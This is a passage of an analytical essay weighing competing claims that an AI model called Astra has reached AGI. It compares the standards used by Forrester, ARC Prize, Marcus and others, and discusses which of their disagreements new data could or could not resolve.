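The consultancy Forrester disagreed with both Huang and Marcus. In August 2025, it defined AGI as software that pursues goals across domains by learning new skills, collaborating, and building tools, and predicted that AGI would arrive in four stages: competent, independent, strategic, and perhaps superintelligent. After Astra's release, Forrester announced that the first stage had arrived. To its credit, it had published its criteria 13 months before applying them.

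Forrester's verdict still rests on thin evidence. For tool-building, it cites the Python libraries that Astra wrote while playing ARC-AGI-3. These appear to come from ARC Prize's separate PRO-LONG runs, in which Astra could write and run code. For self-learning, it cites the same benchmark but concedes that the learning needed OpenAI's memory features and disappears when the run ends. It calls collaboration "the thin leg" because current models don't reliably clarify goals with their users. It also requires a system to carry out related tasks over several days, but none of its evidence addresses that.

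Forrester's "competent AGI" stage is also less demanding than its name suggests. A system at this stage acts effectively "within a specific domain under close supervision". Morris and colleagues would call a system limited to one domain narrow, and their Competent AGI has to match the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks. A company that applied their definition to Forrester's term would greatly overestimate what Forrester had claimed.

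### The verdicts on Astra side by side

None of the most detailed schemes seems to have produced a public verdict on Astra. The verdicts that exist come mostly from individuals and organisations applying looser standards:

| Who gave the verdict | Standard | Verdict | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang | None stated | AGI has arrived | None about abilities |
| Brockman | None stated | "I do think we're there" | Computer use and ARC-AGI-3 |
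| Forrester | First of four stages | Competent AGI | Mainly ARC-AGI-3 |
| ARC Prize | Learning as efficiently as people | Meaningful progress, no claim of AGI | ARC-AGI-3 |
| Marcus | Conventional definitions and the ten tasks | Not AGI | No known success on the ten tasks at launch |
| Walsh | Matching all human cognitive abilities | Probably not AGI | An expectation that people will find trivial failures |
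| Johnson | No stable definition exists | Not AGI on the public evidence | Tests that measure only particular abilities |

Three of the seven verdicts rely mainly on ARC-AGI-3, but they differ. Forrester takes it as evidence that Astra crossed a low threshold, ARC Prize treats it as incomplete, and Brockman cites it in support of a claim that sets no threshold.

### Which disagreements more data would end

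Disagreements about which system somebody tested are the easiest to settle. Huxiu describes a San Francisco shop run by an AI that fell behind on the rent and approved staff leave without checking. The shop lost $62,000 in its first four months. Astra had been out for only a week when the article appeared, so an earlier model almost certainly ran the shop for most of that time. The article's summary also says the model can work independently for 12 hours at a 50% success rate and 70 minutes at 80%. The 12 hours matches METR's figure for Claude Opus 4.6, not the 40 hours reported for Astra, so these numbers may belong to a different model too. Naming the version and harness, then testing that version, would settle such disagreements.

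More data would also help where both sides accept a test that nobody has run yet. Marcus and Brundage disagree about what AI will be able to do, but they have agreed on a list of tasks, a pass mark and a way to choose judges, so the panel's ruling will settle their bet.

Data are less useful when two tests share a name but measure different things. Live Science reports that Astra's hallucination rate was 4.2% on OpenAI's internal tests, down from 12.2% for Sol, while Artificial Analysis measured 51%, down from 92%. OpenAI briefly changed its figure for Astra to 2.0% before restoring it. Anyone checking whether Astra can write obituaries without inventing facts would need to know which test resembles that task, and repeating both tests wouldn't show this.

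Disagreements about which tasks matter are more fundamental. Huxiu contrasts four standards: economic value for OpenAI, learning efficiency for François Chollet, a cognitive profile for Google DeepMind, and the acceleration of research for Anthropic. A model could speed up research enormously and still do badly at most paid work. Johnson asks why economic value should define general intelligence at all, since it depends on labour markets and leaves out care and ethical judgment. No result from Astra can settle that question, because the dispute is about what the term should mean. Data could narrow the dispute only by showing that systems that do well by one standard almost always do well by the others.

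Whether a system counts as AGI also depends on the *reference class*, the group of people it is compared with. Ben Goertzel, one of the researchers who popularised the term AGI, told Musser that Astra did nothing he couldn't do himself, only faster. Even if he is right, Astra could outperform most adults, since few of them can do what an experienced AI researcher does. Testing Astra against children, typical adults and experts would show which groups it matches, but people could agree on those results and still disagree about which group defines AGI.

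A dispute over the *pass mark* would also remain even if measurement were perfect. If Astra completed exactly six of the ten tasks, it would fail the bet, but it might have matched ordinary adults and experts on every listed task that calls for their level of ability.

Extreme results can settle some of these disputes even if people still disagree about definitions. A system that outperformed the best people at every task on every list would pass under any reference class or pass mark, and one that failed nearly everything would fail under all of them. Astra is hard to place because its results fall between these extremes.

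Even then, some critics wouldn't accept performance as enough. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Marcus argues that benchmark performance, even across many tasks, isn't sufficient evidence of general intelligence, and criticises treating observable behaviour as decisive. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, thinks a truly intelligent system shouldn't need to take in the entire internet. He wants one that has read far less than people and learns better than they do. More test scores won't satisfy him, but measurements of how much data a system needs to learn something new could.

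Huxiu argues that if AI had really crossed the AGI threshold, the dispute would have ended. That would mean no system could be AGI while anyone still disputed it. The argument doesn't hold, because people who use different thresholds will disagree about any system that has crossed some of them and not others.

Huang and Brockman gave no criterion for their September claims, so data can neither confirm nor refute them. Either man could fix this in a sentence by saying what Astra would have to fail at for him to withdraw his claim. Huang's March definition could at least be checked, by looking for an app that an AI agent had created and finding out whether it was ever worth a billion dollars.
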